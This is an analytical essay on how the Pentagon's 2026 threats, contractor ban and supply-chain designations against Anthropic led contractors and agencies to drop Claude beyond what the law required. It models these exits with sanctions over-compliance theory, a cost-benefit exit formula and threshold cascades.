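# Anticipatory over-compliance as a channel for state pressure on AI labs

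## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the meaning of over-compliance

Over-compliance means giving up lawful dealings to stay clear of a rule, a threat or an official's displeasure. A bank over-complies when it closes a lawful customer's account because a regulator might object, and an exporter over-complies when it leaves a country altogether although sanctions forbid only a few kinds of trade. Over-compliance is anticipatory when it begins in response to a threat or a signal, before any binding order exists. Economists and lawyers have studied it mostly in banking and in trade under sanctions.

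In 2026 over-compliance affected an AI developer. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for two purposes. (Court papers from that year call it the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names.) On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a social media post that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. Contractors and customers began to pull back within days. Less than four weeks later the government's lawyer told a judge that the ban had no legal effect.

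The episode suggests that a government that wants to punish a company or change its behavior can try to frighten its counterparties, the firms that buy from it, sell to it, lend to it or invest in it. If they leave voluntarily, the government needs no statute. Whether such pressure could make an AI lab give up limits on the use of its models depends on how many counterparties leave, and on how many of those the law would have forced out anyway. Distinguishing voluntary departures from legally required ones depends on knowing what the government ordered in 2026 and under what authority.

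### Over-compliance, de-risking and secondary sanctions

Over-compliance has no authoritative definition. In *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023), the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier uses a broad one, under which a firm over-complies when it refrains from an otherwise desirable transaction, because of some link to a sanctioned country or person, "beyond what is legally mandated by the relevant regime". This can happen in three ways. A firm may restrict its dealings with a target more than the rules require, as when a US bank ends all business with a Russian bank although the sanctions forbid only certain accounts. It may refuse to deal with parties that are not targets, such as a company with one sanctioned shareholder. Or it may follow rules that do not bind it, as European banks do when they apply US sanctions to business with no American connection.

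All three have counterparts in Anthropic's case. A defense contractor that stops using Claude for its civilian customers goes further than the formal ban requires. A contractor that avoids another software company because it builds on Claude is avoiding a firm that nobody designated. And a company with no government work that drops Claude is following a rule that doesn't apply to it.

Verdier quotes a definition by Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, who describes over-compliance as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions". Douhan says firms do this to avoid an accidental violation, protect their reputation or save on compliance costs. Both definitions assume that sanctions are already in force. Anticipatory over-compliance does not require that, which makes it harder to identify, because a firm that reacts to a threat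 may have correctly guessed the rule that follows.

Over-compliance in banking is called de-risking. The European Banking Authority, which Verdier also quotes, says a financial institution de-risks when it refuses or ends relationships with individual customers or whole categories of customers because it associates them with a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. The complaint against banks is mostly about categories, so it is more useful to limit the term to banks that refuse or drop whole categories of customers instead of judging each customer's risk.

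Primary sanctions bind the sanctioning state's own people and companies. Washington, for example, can forbid American banks to deal with a listed company and prosecute those that do. It has no such power over a foreign firm acting abroad, so it uses secondary sanctions to threaten the firm, typically with the loss of access to American markets or banks, if it deals with the target. A German machine maker then has to choose between the target and the United States, and most firms in that position readily choose the United States. Hegseth's post presented a similar choice to both foreign and American companies, which could deal with Anthropic or the US military but not both. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, calls this a "secondary boycott".

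### From contract term to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since November 2024, at first through the software contractor Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of March 26, 2026, the usage policy for Claude Gov ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on Pentagon systems and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

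In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses" by itself and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two above as red lines. It gave partly technical reasons, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Chief executive Dario Amodei also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

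On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's bargaining position a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, without the vendor's own limits. The memo therefore applied to every AI lab that sold to the Pentagon, not only Anthropic.

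The Pentagon argues that the military already answers to the law and to elected leaders, so a private supplier with a say over lawful operations would have a veto that nobody gave it. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool they depend on will work as they intend. Two sources stress the uncertainty that a vendor's limits create: *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling for the government in the other lawsuit, and *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank.

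Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. On February 26 Amodei refused in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the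 Pentagon wanted. He had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### Two posts, two letters and a memo

At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. In the post, which the courts call the Presidential Directive, he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. The order applied to agencies, not private firms, and agencies acted on it at once. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for the government, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor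 too. These actions were not over-compliance by a counterparty, because the agencies are part of the state that was applying the pressure.

Hegseth's post on X, the Hegseth Directive, came a little over an hour after the president's and contained two orders. The first directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step that a statute provides for. The second declared that, "effective immediately", "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the second order covers buying, selling, lending and investing, even when the business is unrelated to defense. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. The post ended with "This decision is final." Neither Hegseth nor the president cited a legal basis in his post.

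The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. On March 2, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, completed a four-page memo on the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4 in two letters that cited different statutes. That morning Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon announced the designation on March 5 (Toropin, 2026, for the Associated Press), so some press accounts give that as the date.

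The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and extended the ban to defense industry contracts. Both of the district court's rulings date her memo March 5, but CBS News, which worked from a copy, gives March 6 in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The later date is very probably right, because The Hill reported a deadline of September 2, which is 180 days after March 6. The memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for mission-critical work in direct support of national security operations, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

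Davies issued a second memo on April 2, a week after the district court blocked the two Directives and one of the two designations. The new memo restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

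### What the two statutes allow

Congress enacted what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 out of concern that a global IT industry left military networks open to attack. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The term "national security system" covers information systems used for intelligence work, for the command of forces or as an integral part of a weapon. The Secretary may exclude a risky source from supplying such systems, directly or through a subcontractor. Before doing so, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The implementing rules do not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to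 a contract. The section does not let the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies or order every defense contractor to stop dealing with it.

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader in one important respect, because it covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. Like the first statute, it applies only to work for the agency, so an agency head can exclude a supplier from the agency's own contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may act immediately and give notice later.

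| Act | Whom it addresses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive, February 27 | Federal agencies | Their own use of Anthropic's technology |
| Hegseth Directive, February 27 | All contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, military or civilian |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, March 3 | Suppliers of national security systems | Anthropic's products in those systems |
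| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts in which it does work for the Pentagon |
| Removal memo, March 6 | Pentagon offices and, through their contracts, contractors | Anthropic's products on Pentagon systems and contract work |

The Hegseth Directive is by far the widest entry for private firms, and the only one that affects a contractor's business with other customers. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, the "Huawei ban", is as broad, since it forbids contractors to use certain telecommunications equipment even in operations unrelated to the government. But Congress wrote that ban into a statute. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a client alert from the days after the posts, compared the two bans and found no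 similar precedent clearly supporting the one on Anthropic.

### The hearing of March 24

The district court asked the government about this gap on March 24, twenty-five days after the post. Counsel for the government knew of no statute that authorized Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and agreed that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Counsel said the department did not intend to terminate contractors over business with Anthropic that was separate from their military work, and that whatever legal effect the post had "flows through" the formal designation. Counsel answered "I don't know" when asked why Hegseth had published the statement.

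The government disowned the order but would not accept an injunction against it. Counsel said that the Pentagon "is continuing to assess the situation" and would take action as needed to reduce the risk from Anthropic. A contractor that followed the hearing therefore learned that the ban had no legal force, but also that the Pentagon wanted to remain free to act. The court enjoined the ban two days later, but as of late August neither Hegseth nor anyone else had rescinded his post.

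### Required, unclear or beyond the law

The statutes and the government's concessions let us sort any withdrawal from Anthropic into one of three classes. It is required by law if a measure with statutory authority, in force at the time, obliged the firm to withdraw. It is unclear if the official texts and statements conflict enough that careful lawyers could disagree. It is beyond what the law required if its only basis was the Hegseth Directive or the general mood. Only the last class is over-compliance in the full sense. The date of a withdrawal matters as much as the use being ended, because no designation existed between February 27 and March 3.

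The first case is a contractor that has built Claude into a weapons system. Section 3252 covers computer systems integral to weapons, and section 4713 also reaches subcontracts. From the designation onwards, the contractor had to remove Claude, subject to the phase-out and its exemptions. This requirement survived the district court's March 26 decision to block the section 3252 designation, because the separate designation under section 4713 remained in force. The appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation in September, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists Anthropic's request for a rehearing as still open in November. A contractor that removed Claude on March 1, however, acted on a post alone. The Pentagon could always have asked for the change as a customer, but no supply-chain order yet required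 it. Because that contractor guessed correctly about the rule that followed, its removal of Claude is weaker evidence of the power of threats than a withdrawal that no rule ever required.

The second case is a contractor whose engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for the Pentagon. Claude helps make the software but is not part of it. At the March 24 hearing, government counsel agreed that the section 3252 designation did not prohibit this, even for a national security system, if the contractor used the tool under a general license. The removal memo, however, told contractors to stop using any Anthropic product on work tied to Pentagon contracts. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory went further and asked its contractors to find all use of Anthropic anywhere in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1, Breaking Defense reported.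 A contractor could cite government statements for either keeping or dropping Claude Code, so this case is unclear, and a count of over-compliance should leave it out or show it separately.

The third example, a defense contractor whose customer-service chatbot runs on Claude, comes from the judge. Neither statute covers the chatbot, and counsel disclaimed any plan to end contracts over such use. The D.C. Circuit, which otherwise sided with the government, also noted in an April 8 order that the Pentagon had not prohibited contractors from using Claude on work for anyone else. A contractor that drops the chatbot therefore does more than the law requires, whatever the date, and one that dropped it before March 3 was over-complying in anticipation. Any estimate of the channel's strength has to rest on how many contractors went beyond the law in this way and how quickly they did so.

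The district court's August ruling poses a serious difficulty for this scheme, because it undercuts the view that the Hegseth Directive was an informal statement and the reactions to it were voluntary. The government had argued that a post Hegseth had no power to issue could not count as a final order. The court instead treated the contractor ban as final agency action, which courts can review, because the head of the department had issued it in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. In the court's view, the informal process did not change that. On this reading, a contractor that gave up its chatbot on February 28 was obeying an order, though an unlawful one.

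The withdrawal still counts as going beyond what the law required, since the government concedes that there was no valid authority for requiring it. But the contractor did not necessarily misjudge its position. The court pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and could have enforced the ban by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with firms that ignored it. On February 28 a company with a Pentagon contract coming up for renewal could not have known whether that would happen.

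## Why a firm drops a supplier it may lawfully keep

A contractor deciding whether to drop Claude has to compare what the supplier is worth to it with what it might lose by staying. Verdier describes the same comparison for firms that trade under sanctions. They set the expected benefit of a transaction against the penalty, discounted by the probability that the authorities manage to impose it. A government contractor has more to fear from lost contracts than from a fine, so the terms need adapting. Let R be the firm's yearly revenue from the state, s the share of that revenue it would lose if the state punished it, and p the chance of punishment. Let b be what the supplier is worth to the firm per year over the next best one, switching costs included. The firm leaves when

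p × s × R > b

As an illustration, suppose a contractor has R = $500 million, s = 0.2 and b = $0.6 million. Punishment would cost it $100 million, so it drops the supplier once p passes 0.6 percent. A smaller contractor with R = $20 million and the same s and b would lose only $4 million, so it keeps the supplier until p reaches 15 percent. If both firms put the risk at 5 percent, only the large one drops the supplier.

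The threat's legal validity matters only insofar as it changes p. On March 24, government counsel conceded that the contractor ban had no legal effect, which gave contractors a reason to lower their estimates of p. But to justify keeping Claude, the large firm in the example would still have had to be more than 99.4 percent sure that nobody at the Pentagon would hold that choice against it.

The formula overstates the loss because it counts revenue, and a firm that loses a contract also avoids some of the cost of performing it. At a profit margin of 10 percent, the large contractor would lose $10 million and would drop the supplier at a 6 percent risk of punishment. The small one would lose $0.4 million, which is less than b, so it would keep the supplier even if punishment were certain. The true figures probably lie between these and the earlier ones, because a company can't dismiss staff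 and close offices the day a contract ends.

### What moves each term

Uncertainty about a rule makes p hard to estimate. Verdier argues that firms respond by making one rough estimate for a whole category of dealings, such as everything connected with one country, instead of judging each transaction. He cites work by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, who found that legal uncertainty generally pushes compliance above the level the rule sets. The Hegseth Directive's wording was more broad than vague, but Hegseth cited no statute and named no penalty, so contractors had little basis for estimating p.

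Firms also expect rules to expand. Gordon (2025), in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, gives the example of Xiaomi, a Chinese consumer electronics maker. In November 2020 the Trump administration barred Americans from trading the public securities of firms on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies", which later included Xiaomi. The ban covered only this trading, but some American and foreign companies ended other business with firms on the list because they feared for their reputations and were unsure what legal restrictions might follow. The Biden administration later removed Xiaomi from the list.

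An official's discretion affects both p and s. A regulator that fines a bank has to identify a violation and may have to defend the fine in court. An official who passes over a contractor at the next award can cite price or quality, and the contractor would struggle to prove that Claude was the reason. How much the contractor could lose depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace it. A company that supplies interchangeable IT services could lose all its Pentagon work, while the only maker of a weapon the military needs could lose very little. Some of the largest contractors may therefore have less to fear than their revenue suggests.

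The courts offer limited protection. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, criticizes the September appeals ruling for deferring to the Pentagon on national security. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the government need not show hostile intent. CCIA has an interest in a narrow reading, but it is right that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. A vendor that openly enforces the limits in its license now has to consider whether it could also be labeled a supply-chain risk.

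So far the formula has treated the firm as one person, but the people who decide don't bear the benefits and risks equally. A compliance officer who approves a risky relationship may have to answer for it if an investigation follows, but nobody blames the officer for business the company never did. Gordon gives the example of a hypothetical bank deciding whether to accept a charity that works in Afghanistan. Staff spend weeks or months on background checks, screen every payment against lists of sanctioned names and refer the decision to senior management. Other banks and regulators may then start asking about the bank, and the results of extra audits can count in managers' performance reviews. Everyone involved has a reason to recommend refusal, even though the charity is lawful. In the formula, b is close to zero for the compliance officer while the penalty is not, so almost any risk of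 punishment is enough to favor refusal. This prediction can be checked against officers' own accounts. A software contractor may behave differently from a bank, because its engineers use Claude every day and would notice the loss.

Close substitutes reduce b, the supplier's advantage over its nearest rival. If Claude saves a company $10 million a year and another lab's model would save it $9.4 million, b is $0.6 million before counting switching costs. Competition between labs therefore makes any single lab easier to drop. The state may also pay part of the cost of switching. *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, a March 2, 2026 alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, told contractors that they might be entitled to a higher price or more time if the government's action disrupted their work.

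Keeping a supplier for only some purposes adds costs. A contractor that must keep Claude out of Pentagon work but wants it for civilian customers needs separate accounts, staff training and checks. If these cost $0.4 million a year, the benefit of staying falls from $0.6 million to $0.2 million, and the large contractor leaves at a risk of 0.2 percent. If they cost more than $0.6 million, it leaves even when p is zero. In that case it leaves because of the formal designation, which made the separation necessary, and not because it fears an official. Someone counting withdrawals from outside would have trouble distinguishing these from withdrawals caused by fear.

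### How withdrawal spreads

The Pentagon deals directly with prime contractors, which hire subcontractors, which hire others. A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, applies supply-chain orders down this chain. According to Mayer Brown, a contractor must check a government website for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether its work involves a banned product. It must report any such product within three business days and its plan for dealing with the problem within ten. Subcontractors at every tier have the same duties. The clause doesn't prohibit using a banned product for purposes unrelated to federal work.

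A prime contractor can investigate its own use of Claude fairly easily, but verifying that dozens of subcontractors keep their Pentagon work separate from everything else is much harder. It can avoid the problem by requiring them not to use Claude at all. Gordon describes similar clauses in sanctions practice. Lenders often forbid a borrower to use a loan for any business involving a sanctions target, even if that business is lawful, and they usually tell borrowers who object to take the terms or leave them. One American payments company lists thirty "sanctioned" countries and regions in its terms of service, although only seven are under sanctions broad enough to prohibit its services.

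The subcontractor then faces a different calculation from the prime's. Suppose it earns $3 million a year from the prime, would lose all of it, and has the same b of $0.6 million. It drops Claude once p passes 20 percent. If the prime asks for a signed statement that the subcontractor doesn't use Claude, refusing makes the loss nearly certain, even though the prime itself may be acting on a risk of one percent. The demand also comes from a private company, which can normally set such terms even where the Pentagon has no authority to impose them.

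Lawyers' warnings reach firms that have received no demand. On March 2 Mayer Brown wrote that none of the available legal authorities extended to commercial use, but recommended cataloguing that use anyway because of Hegseth's statement. Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, an alert from another law firm, told contractors that nothing yet required them to stop using Claude, but advised them to list every use and plan how to discontinue or isolate it. Mondaq's *US Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, an alert on a legal news site, was much less careful. It said the label forces companies seeking Pentagon business to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, though neither statute requires this.

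Preparing an inventory takes little work and doesn't commit a firm to anything. But it makes dropping Claude easier, because the firm then knows where it uses Claude and what would replace it. It also creates a record, so others can see that a manager who keeps Claude chose to do so. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, although the ruling concerned only work for the Pentagon.

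Not all legal advice favored dropping the supplier. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) told companies to consider the government's aggressive use of its national security powers before seeking any federal contracts. A firm with a small R and a large b might give up the state as a customer and keep Claude.

### A small cascade

Each firm that drops a supplier can also raise the risk for those that keep it. A contractor that still uses Claude is easier to single out when one in ten contractors use it than when nine in ten do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have made the same choice. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. In his main example, joining a riot becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police are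 less likely to arrest any one participant. Keeping Claude can likewise be safer when more contractors keep it, and riskier as they leave.

Suppose each of ten contractors believes that the chance of punishment is 1 percent when nobody has left and rises by one percentage point with every exit. Under the exit formula, each contractor has a critical value of p, equal to b divided by s × R. Suppose these values rise in steps of one percentage point, from 0.6 percent for the first contractor to 9.6 percent for the tenth. The first, which is the large contractor from the earlier example, leaves at once. This raises the risk to 2 percent, so the second leaves. The risk then rises to 3 percent and the third leaves, and eventually all ten do. The small contractor, with a critical value of 15 percent, would still stay because the risk stops at 11 percent.

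Suppose the second firm is replaced by one whose critical value is 2.6 percent. The first firm still leaves and the risk rises to 2 percent, but no firm's critical value lies between 1 and 2 percent, so the process stops after one exit, even though only one firm in the group has changed. Granovetter built the same contrast with a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds ran from 0 to 99. All 100 riot, but if a person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one does. In general, if F(x) is the share of the group with thresholds at or below x, and r is the share that has acted so far, the share at the next step is F(r). The process ends where F(r) = r.

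Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer individuals' attitudes from what the group does. If many contractors dropped Anthropic, most of them might not have taken the original threat seriously, and if only one did, the others might still feel unsafe. The first few exits deserve the closest attention, especially if they include a prime contractor as prominent as Lockheed Martin.

The model assumes that firms can see one another leave and that the state can see who has stayed. But a company's choice of software is mostly private, unlike a person's presence in a public square. Press reports, supplier questionnaires and demands such as the Air Force laboratory's request for a list of all Anthropic use reveal some of these choices. Officials might also lose interest in the last few holdouts once most contractors have complied, and p would then level off or fall.

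### When pressure moves the target

Let L be the loss the lab expects from refusing the state's demand, and M any part of that loss that would continue even if it yielded. Let V be the value it places on the red line, counting its principles, its staff's loyalty and its reputation as well as money. Yielding avoids only L − M, so the lab should yield only if L − M exceeds V. Suppose L is 100 and V is 60. The lab should yield if doing so would avoid 80 of the loss, but refuse if it would avoid only 40, even though L is the same in both cases.

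The economist Thomas Schelling made a version of this point about military threats in *The Art of Commitment*. A threat is meant to give someone a choice, so "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't". The promise is easy to believe when the threat is meant to deter someone from acting, because the threatening side confirms it every day it holds its fire. It is harder to believe when the threat is meant to make someone act, which Schelling called compellence. Someone who obeys an order to move back a mile cannot be sure they won't be ordered back another. Schelling added that the threatening side must be able to stop or reverse the pressure when the other side complies, because otherwise the other side has no reason to comply.

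Pressure through counterparties meets that last condition poorly. A secretary of defense can withdraw a designation but cannot make a company reinstall Claude. A contractor that has paid to switch would have to pay again to return, so it may stay away even if p falls to its level before the threat. These lost customers belong to M and give the lab no reason to yield. The channel should therefore be most effective before counterparties start to leave, when the lab can still avoid nearly all of the loss. After they leave, only the business that might return and the business still at risk can influence the lab's decision.

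Power makes a state's assurances harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read about a hypothetical dispute with China. The descriptions varied China's strength and its record of restraint. Greater strength made China's threats more credible but its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Citizens imagining a conflict between states are in a different position from executives negotiating a contract, but the same logic applies, because an agency strong enough to frighten hundreds of contractors can also come back with another demand.

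Anthropic had reasons to doubt that yielding would end the dispute. It had already given up most of its restrictions in the fall of 2025, and the Pentagon then demanded that it drop the rest. Hegseth's post ended by calling the decision final, which gave Anthropic little assurance that yielding would help. But Emil Michael's March 4 message that the two sides were "very close" suggested that a deal could still stop the punishment.

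The assurance is clearer for other labs, which can see that the Pentagon has not punished companies that accept its terms. The case also deters them from refusing. Law360's *DOD-Anthropic Fallout Sends Warning Signal to Contractors* described the designation as a message to government contractors to comply or face the consequences. Punishing Anthropic could therefore serve the Pentagon's purpose even if Anthropic never changed its position.

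### Prudence and pressure

A skeptic could reply that this is ordinary business caution. Companies leave suppliers that face bankruptcy or a serious lawsuit, and a supplier in a fight with the Pentagon poses a similar risk. Verdier similarly argues that nobody should expect firms under sanctions rules to stop exactly where the law does, because over-compliance is a rational response to uncertain rules. He quotes Emmanuel Breen's remark that prudence is "an inherent component of any compliance programme".

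The objection is right that the managers are not necessarily cowardly or confused. It is also right about some of the evidence. A firm that lists its uses of Claude has not withdrawn, and one that leaves because separating civilian from military work costs too much would have left without any threat from Hegseth. But a threat can be what makes an exit prudent, just as it can make paying protection money prudent for a shopkeeper. If the firm would have stayed with p set to zero, the threat caused the exit, however sensible the exit was.

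Verdier even doubts that over-compliance harms the policy behind sanctions. Precise rules can show evaders how to get around them, so officials may reasonably tolerate some vagueness. Sanctions also work by doing economic harm to people connected with a target, and extra withdrawals may add to that harm. He contrasts this with money-laundering controls, where blocking a payment unrelated to crime achieves nothing. The supply-chain statutes resemble money-laundering controls in this respect. They are meant to keep risky products out of particular systems, and a contractor that removes Claude from a customer-service chatbot does not make any weapon safer. Such withdrawals help the government only if it aims to pressure Anthropic.

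It can therefore be rational for a firm to drop a supplier even though no law requires it and no official could lawfully order it. For a contractor with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, dropping the chatbot makes sense even at a risk below 1 percent, though Hegseth had no authority to demand it. Judge Lin's (2026) injunction of March 26 left the Pentagon free, as a customer, to move to other AI providers as long as it did so lawfully.

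A ban on all business with Anthropic goes beyond a customer's choice. According to hearing notes published by Lawfare, government counsel told a district court that the boycott was no longer part of the case, but that an across-the-board ban would be "getting more into regulatory framework". If enough contractors decide separately to drop Claude from their civilian products, Anthropic loses customers that the Pentagon had no authority to take away.

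## What defense contractors did before the formal designation

Hegseth signed Anthropic's formal designation on March 3, 2026, and the company received it the next day. Before he signed it, contractors had only a warning, two social media posts and their lawyers' guesses to go on, so anything they gave up was in anticipation of a designation.

The warning was public more than a week before the posts. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), published on February 19, quoted an official saying "We're dead serious" about the Pentagon's threat to cut off Anthropic and make its own vendors do the same. The Pentagon had not yet given Anthropic a deadline.

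### The question to Boeing and Lockheed Martin

On Wednesday, February 25, two days before the deadline, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. It planned to ask "all the traditional primes", the large contractors that build its aircraft and weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Boeing's defense division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A Boeing executive added that the company had once sought a partnership and found Anthropic "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry". Lockheed confirmed that the Pentagon had contacted it about its exposure ahead of "a potential supply chain risk declaration". Neither company announced a withdrawal, but Boeing had no active contracts to end, so its case isn't evidence of either resistance or compliance.

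Axios cautioned that asking suppliers to report their use of Claude is very different from forcing them to stop, and that the Pentagon might only be trying to make Anthropic give in. But the request could affect contractors even if it was a bluff. Once a contractor has told the Pentagon where it uses Claude, officials can check later whether it has stopped. Reporting heavy use therefore raises p, the chance of punishment, in the exit condition p × s × R > b. The inquiry also gave Lockheed two days to look for alternatives before anyone announced a ban.

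Contractors could also read that the Pentagon wanted both to replace Anthropic and to punish it. A senior defense official told Axios that week that disentangling the military from Claude would be painful, and that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand".

### Federal agencies and the war in Iran

After the two posts on Friday, February 27, civilian agencies moved fastest. The Northern District of California's August ruling lists their reactions. On Friday the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar announcement on Monday, and on Tuesday the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access until it received further guidance. Venable told its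 clients that the General Services Administration had also removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts that agencies buy from.

The agencies were carrying out the president's order, so their actions weren't voluntary, even though the district court later held that most of the agencies it considered had broken a law limiting their power to impose sanctions. No valid order bound private firms before the formal designation, so a firm's withdrawal is much better evidence of what a threat can do than the agencies' actions are.

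The agencies' speed probably still influenced private firms, because it showed contractors that officials were treating the posts as orders and gave them a reason to raise their estimates of p. Some instructions also affected private work directly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. Private contractors run its laboratories, and a contractor there that stopped using Claude was following a customer's instructions rather than over-complying.

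The military itself kept using Claude. The war against Iran began on February 28, and Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) cites a defense official who said that parts of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used the model in the campaign along with other AI tools. Claude was embedded in Maven, the Palantir system helping the military choose and rank targets, according to Washington Post sources cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that even beginning to move these operations to other models would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

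None of this violated the two Directives, which gave the Pentagon up to six months to change suppliers. But Hegseth's ban on contractors took effect "immediately". Read literally, it required a contractor to shut down a customer-service chatbot that evening, while the military could keep using the same model in combat until late August. An official who assesses supply-chain threats told Defense One that there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from Claude. A contractor that knew all this had little reason to think the software dangerous, but it did have to fear the displeasure of officials, which the war did not reduce.

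### What the lawyers advised

By Monday, March 2, the posts had left contractors "scrambling to understand" whether they could still use Claude, take part in commercial deals that involved it, or supply it under a federal contract, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

Mayer Brown told contractors that day to sort their uses of Claude into three groups: work on government contracts, functions that support the whole business, and purely commercial activity. It advised them to plan for possibly losing Claude across the organization, and to prepare a written case for keeping it where a federal contract depended on it. In one passage the firm mistakenly attributed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" to President Trump, which made it look like a presidential order.

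Venable wrote that contractors might receive guidance to dissociate themselves from Anthropic on government-funded work "and potentially even commercial work", but said the legal basis was unclear. A client that acted on this forecast would have given up lawful business because of a rule that did not exist and that, for commercial work, never came into force.

The advice could also reach companies that had no dealings with the Pentagon. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) told contractors to look for Claude inside other vendors' products, such as online software, developer tools and AI assistants. A contractor might then ask the maker of its proposal-writing software whether the product runs on Claude. Even if the software company has no federal business, it now knows that using Claude could make it lose a customer. If running two versions is expensive, it may switch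 all its customers to another model, without the Pentagon contacting it or even knowing that it exists.

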